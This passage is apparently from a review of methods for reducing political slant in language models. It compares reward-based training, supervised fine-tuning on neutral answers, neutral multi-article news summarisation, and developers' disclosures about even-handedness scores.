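| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |
| Answers that volunteer opposing views | 39% | 43% |

In Phan and colleagues' main comparison, the trained model scored higher than all seven commercial models on both balance and helpfulness. It didn't become more helpful by dropping caveats, since it included opposing views slightly more often than before. But a score of 61.5% still leaves a lot of asymmetry. A model would score about the same if the judge found a slight bias in three-quarters of the pairs.

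Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to grade these results, so that Qwen couldn't score well just by learning which answers the Gemini judge rates highly. The gain was smaller when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the grader, with balance rising from 20.6% to 45.2%, but the trained model still ranked first.

The test also resembles the training, because two of its five request templates begin "Tell me how good" or "Tell me how bad", like the one-sided training prompts. Balance rose by 40 and 55 points on those two templates and by 33 to 40 points on the other three, so most of the improvement carried over to requests with different wording.

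The training changed opinions that it didn't target. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between policy proposals and placed it on an axis derived from simulated politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still on the Democrats' side. When Qwen was forced to choose which people to save, the value it put on people of various political orientations typically differed from the value it put on moderates by a factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards.

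### What the results leave open

Phan and colleagues conclude that the method preserves overall helpfulness, but they measured helpfulness only on political requests. They report no tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge in the paper or its appendices. LoRA changes relatively little of the model, so serious damage to these abilities may be unlikely, but a developer would have to check. A model that never refuses one-sided political requests is also more useful to propagandists of every party.

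The anchors define what counts as balanced, and a language model wrote them all. Suppose the left anchor for a topic has a stance of −0.8 and the right anchor only +0.4. The midpoint is −0.2, so training would reward a slight left lean as perfect balance. Phan and colleagues compared four models as possible anchor writers. GPT-5.5 did badly, because the left and right answers were almost or entirely alike in 55.4% of its pairs. Gemini wrote usable pairs 97.6% of the time. But they checked whether the two anchors differed and whether either one refused or argued the wrong way, not whether the anchors were equally far from the centre. They suggest that people could write and label the anchors instead.

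The topics come from American and Western politics, and the filter removed regional conflicts that don't fit the US left–right divide. Every prompt was a single message, so the training may not prevent a slant that builds up as a user reveals their politics over a conversation.

The biggest problem for neutral tasks is the substance score. The judge's instructions give zero to "encyclopedia mode", meaning an answer that describes a topic factually "but never evaluates or synthesizes". A fair account of the visa dispute that left the verdict to the reader could therefore earn nothing. The verdict can be nuanced, but the judge is still looking for one. Stray and colleagues' raters, by contrast, agreed most often on answers with one short paragraph for each side. A developer who wants a neutral explainer could keep the multiplication and give the substance points for covering each side's main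 arguments. Phan and colleagues didn't test this version.

### Training on a few hundred neutral answers

Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model to answer like an encyclopedia, a style that Phan and colleagues' judge penalises. Four writers produced 300 answers to questions on 89 controversial US topics, such as lowering the drinking age. Some answers were neutral and others deliberately one-sided. The writers criticised one another's drafts, and other people rated the neutrality of each answer from 0 to 5.

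The researchers then compared several ways of training PaLM 2, an older Google model. SFT used the 132 best answers. Reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on all 300 answers, so it could also learn from the bad ones. The table shows results on 30 topics that were not in the training data. An answer counts as neutral if Gemini 1.5 judged that it met the standard. Gemini's judgments agreed with the human ratings 95% of the time on the original 300 answers. In every row except the first, the model had a written instruction to be neutral.

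| Training | Neutral | Supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no instruction | 43.0% | 54.7% | 27.0% |
| None | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| SFT, all parameters | 92.3% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, all parameters | 95.0% | 62.9% | 38.2% |
| SFT with LoRA | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, both with LoRA | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

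The instruction to be neutral, on its own, made answers more neutral, but fewer of them gave supporting details and twice as many were oversimplified. Phan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added Anthropic's even-handedness prompt to Claude. Training largely removed the trade-off in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, where the best version was the most neutral and the most detailed.

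Training all the parameters on so few examples caused overfitting. After full SFT, 80% of answers on the training topics had supporting details, but only 53.7% of answers on new topics did. The LoRA versions performed about equally well on both.

Reinforcement learning also worked better after SFT. Without the instruction, SFT with LoRA raised the share of neutral answers on new topics from 43% to 90%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94%. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 50.7%. SFT probably helps by giving the model good answers to reinforce.

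The measure of supporting details checks whether an answer contains specific claims but not whether they are true, so a model could score well by inventing statistics. Hoffmann and colleagues also chose how to define neutrality. They left out topics with a scientific consensus and deliberately treated moral and spiritual arguments as equal to scientific ones. A model trained this way might present a settled question as disputed.

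Writing the neutral answers took a modest amount of work. A first draft of three answers took one to two hours, including research, so all 172 in the dataset would have needed roughly 60 to 115 hours before revisions. The four writers were similar in age and income, so they could still have shared a blind spot.

### Fine-tuning for neutral summaries

Two studies trained models to merge a left, a centrist and a right article on the same event into one neutral summary. Both used news collected by AllSides, a site that rates outlets' political leanings, along with summaries written by experts.

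Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned BART, a small and very old summariser, and called the result NeutraSum. Ordinary SFT teaches a model to imitate the expert summaries. They added two penalties, or losses, and gave all three goals equal weight. The equal-distance loss is

|similarity to left articles − similarity to right articles|,

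where similarity compares the embeddings of the texts. A summary with similarities of 0.62 and 0.58 has a loss of 0.04. The contrastive loss pulls the summary's embedding towards the expert's summary and pushes it away from partisan articles.

The equal-distance loss is a weak guide to stance. Its left-wing and right-wing articles come from a separate dataset and can concern any subject, so a summary about abortion may have to be equally distant from a left-wing article on taxes and a right-wing one on immigration. The loss would also be zero for a summary that resembled neither article.

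NeutraSum improved only slightly on earlier models. Its summaries scored 1.72 for emotional intensity, compared with 1.81 for the better of two earlier models trained on AllSides news and 1.48 for the experts' summaries. Its emotional tone score was 2.88, compared with 2.89. Its summaries contained 52.9% of the words in the experts' summaries, up from about 35% for the earlier models, but BLEU, another measure of overlap, hardly changed. Longer summaries could explain both overlap results.

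Calm language can still shift a text's stance. In one example about President Biden cancelling a trip, the expert wrote that "negotiations on his administration's spending bills have stalled", while NeutraSum's output described the cancellation as coming "amid a partisan divide over federal funding". Neither sentence is emotional, but the expert's ties the problem to the president's own bills, while NeutraSum's attributes it to both parties.

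Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, addressed the choice of facts more directly. Their system lists the events in each article, links them by time and cause, and labels any moral judgement attached to them. It then matches events across the three articles. An event found in all three is probably central to the story, while an event found in only one may reflect that outlet's slant. The summariser receives the resulting event graph along with the articles.

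| Model | Polarisation score (lower is better) | Word overlap with expert (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 75.9 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4, told to work out the graph first | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 30.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with the graph | 27.9 | 45.1 |

Most of the reduction doesn't require the graph. Llama 2 scored 30.3 after ordinary fine-tuning, and a single worked example in the prompt cut GPT-3.5's score from 77.3 to 44.3. The score may partly measure how closely a summary follows the AllSides house style.

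The models differ much less in human ratings. Raters scored GPT-4 with a plain prompt 79.5 for freedom from biased information (100 is best), the fine-tuned Llama 84.6 and the version with the graph 89.7. GPT-4 included more of the important content (97.4 against 87.2 for Llama with the graph) and invented less. A newspaper that chose GPT-4 would get more complete summaries with slightly more slant.

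The models in both studies are obsolete, but nobody appears to have compared the methods with a model from 2026. The problem persists in newer models. Most of the open models that Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tested produced lopsided summaries from balanced news. A current model could probably list and match the events by itself, so Lei and Huang's idea may still work as a prompt. NeutraSum's special losses are less worth reusing. The expert summaries will probably remain useful as SFT examples for any model.

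### What developers disclose

Anthropic has described a method but not how much it helps. Since early 2024, it has used "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching a list of written traits. Anthropic has published several of the political traits, under which Claude should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views, and avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views".

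These traits may conflict with another of Anthropic's aims, that Claude make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. A model that has learned to avoid political rhetoric may hold back when asked for a persuasive essay. This could be one reason Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest helpfulness score of the seven commercial models in Phan and colleagues' main comparison, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

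Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company still combines character training with a system prompt. It reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are not clearly better than the scores of its 2025 models, perhaps because those were already near the maximum. The scores also don't show how much character training contributed, since they reflect the system prompt and everything else about the model too. Measuring its effect would require comparing the same model with and without character training, and Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison. Three outside organisations are reviewing how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

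OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors, but it did not identify the training change responsible. Phan and colleagues also found an improvement, with GPT-5 scoring 42.6% on balance compared with 28.4% for GPT-4o. But the next version, GPT-5.1, fell back to 31.9%. Helpfulness dropped from 86.8% in GPT-5 to 50.8% in GPT-5.2, then rose to 76.3% in GPT-5.5. Balance also fell in xAI's models, with Grok 4.3 scoring about half as high as Grok 4.1 Fast.

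The companies don't explain these swings, which could be deliberate or side effects of unrelated training. Either way, an improvement in one release may not carry over to the next, so a business that relies on a model's neutrality should test each new version.

### Comparing the stages

| What the developer changes | Evidence that it helps | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of pretraining data | No direct test | Very high, because it requires a new pretraining run | Equal space for true and false claims |
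| SFT examples | Good for answers to political questions | Low, a few hundred good examples | Refusals in place of balance, and overfitting |
| Preference pairs | Mixed | Moderate | Less neutral answers if raters prefer ones that take a side |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | Best for balance and helpfulness together | Moderate, because a judge must score every sampled answer | A slanted judge or slanted anchors |

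Rebalancing the pretraining data is the least attractive option because it is expensive and existing filters seem to change the strength of a slant more than its direction. It might still change word choices that later training misses, but nobody has tested this.

SFT is the obvious change to try first, because it worked in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment and corrected every slanted model in Liu, Xu and colleagues' study. But the training examples have to show the behaviour the developer wants. Training on WildChat made models more neutral largely by teaching them to refuse, which doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of the visa debate.

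Preference pairs are harder to use well. Evenly matched pairs leave an existing slant in place. To correct it, the developer has to know its direction and size on each issue and choose pairs that push the other way. Keeping every rater's vote preserves disagreement but doesn't show where the middle is. Checking ordinary preference data for a value gap may work better than using preference tuning as the main remedy.

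Rewards can correct a slant that the developer hasn't measured beforehand, because the judge scores each new answer against a fixed target. The correction therefore depends heavily on that target. The results come from small or old models, and balanced answers don't prove that the slant is gone. Tam found partisan structure inside a model whose answers were neutral.

Summaries and edits should match the stance of the source text. A developer could score how closely a summary's stance matches the article's, then multiply that score by the share of the article's main arguments that the summary keeps. A summary that turned a strongly conservative column into neutral prose would lose points for stance, and one that kept the column's tone but dropped half its arguments would lose points for coverage. Nobody appears to have tried this reward, but it would discourage both drift and compression if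 the judge could rate the stance of partisan and neutral texts equally well.
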